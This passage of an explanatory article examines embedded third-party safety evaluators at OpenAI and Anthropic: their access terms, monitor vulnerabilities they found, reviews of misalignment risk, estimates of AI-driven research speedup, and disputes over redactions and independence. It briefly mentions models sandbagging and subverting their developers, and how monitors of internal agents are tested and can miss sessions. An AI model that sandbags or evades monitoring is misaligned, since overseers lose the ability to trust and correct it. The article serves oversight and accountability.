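| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
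| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | – | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire also publishes some |

Apollo Research can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo Research might establish this from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

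Transluce will likewise report which requests OpenAI granted and which it refused. Readers can then tell whether Transluce found no problem in an area or never got to look there.

### Inspecting a model and intervening

Most of these terms concern what assessors may look at. Goodfire has the clearest permission to work on a model's internals, since its researchers analyse them with the company's own platform. That permission probably includes training probes. Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests on the models OpenAI makes available, and Apollo Research gets tools and computing power for independent tests.

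METR can run experiments to draw out misbehaviour in the OpenAI training run. OpenAI describes METR's access to the checkpoints as sampling, which suggests that these experiments rely on text. At Anthropic, METR has nearly the same access as the company's risk assessors, so it could use probes and steering if they do.

None of the announced terms appears to give assessors a right to steer or fine-tune a model, although "independent testing" could cover either if the developer agrees. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning exposed an ability that transcripts, prompts and probes had not, so an assessor who suspects sandbagging in one of these models would probably need permission to use the most promising method.

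No assessor can stop a release. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings. But if the committee does nothing about a flaw in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, Transluce can't warn the public about it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank supervisor acts for the state. This objection seems right. Even a legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't necessarily give the auditor such authority. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, but that requirement doesn't itself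 let the auditor block a model.

### What the access has produced

The most concrete results so far are discoveries of security flaws. In March, a METR employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in Anthropic's agent monitoring. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent system and found new vulnerabilities, which they reported in October. These results are good evidence that embedded work is useful, because the companies' own staff had missed the flaws.

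The two organisations had less success with the Hugging Face incident. They spent six days at OpenAI in July and August but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

**The October review.** Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of this claim. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because the conclusion rests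 mainly on the models' limited abilities, it needs to be checked again for each stronger model.

The review appeared five days after Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access, but was not based on that access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic required no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

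In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

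Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months. The team also thought 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace was plausible, in which case the same progress would take about nine months or four months, respectively.

The benchmark evidence is consistent with all of these rates. In METR's main analysis, a combined index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase, but this was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, employees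 estimated that Anthropic's strongest internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and speeding up individual work does not necessarily speed up model improvement by the same factor.

The assessment was most useful as a check on what Anthropic had told the public. The published risk report described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Readers of the public version would therefore have thought the company was further from doubling its research speed than its own staff believed.

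Anthropic uses the pace of research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate of the pace. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

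Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since instructions for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors and could worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow. However, Anthropic's right to redact was broad in this case, covering any non-public information. Most of the work took place before the October announcement, so later reports will be a better test of the new terms. A second evaluator could examine the same evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR, without revealing confidential information.

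### Disputes over scope and independence

Critics have directed most of their complaints at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can point out what assessors are missing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

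OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the assessors have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company also said they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. But the lack of a standard is a poor excuse for falling short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

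Apollo Research has also complained about the scope of its assignment. It set out to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". An assessment that narrow might find a problem in that part of training, but it could not establish that models had behaved well when used across the company.

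The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared two months before OpenAI's announcement. It calls for independent evaluators who keep editorial control and come from several organisations with different expertise. It also calls for openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as highly privileged employees. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, so the letter partly represents the evaluators' side of a negotiation.

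By these conditions, Anthropic does better on depth of access, while OpenAI has embedded a wider range of organisations. Transluce's terms fall short on publication, because the forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy. Goodfire may not meet the independence condition. Mowshowitz says its role resembles contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. Its work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessment meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers gives others little assurance.

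Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the models' alignment. They say a developer should give a specific reason whenever it refuses information. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer should name a senior employee accountable for its response and publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

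They also want assessments to be continuous, which so far only Anthropic has promised. A six-week assessment can find a flaw in a monitor but may end before the developer fixes it. However, evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its assumptions.

Gyges doubts that METR is independent even now. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes donations rather than fees for its assessments, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. This largely resolves the concern about money, but the social ties remain a concern. METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, which counts in its favour, although nobody can tell what an auditor with weaker ties would have concluded from the same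 evidence.

Full access gives an independent assessor only the opportunity to gather evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. For example, if a developer claims that its monitor covers every internal agent session, an assessor could draw 300 sessions at random from independent server records and look for each one in the monitor's logs. If none is missing, the monitor probably misses fewer than 1% of sessions. The assessor has to choose the sample because the developer could leave out sessions it had failed to monitor.
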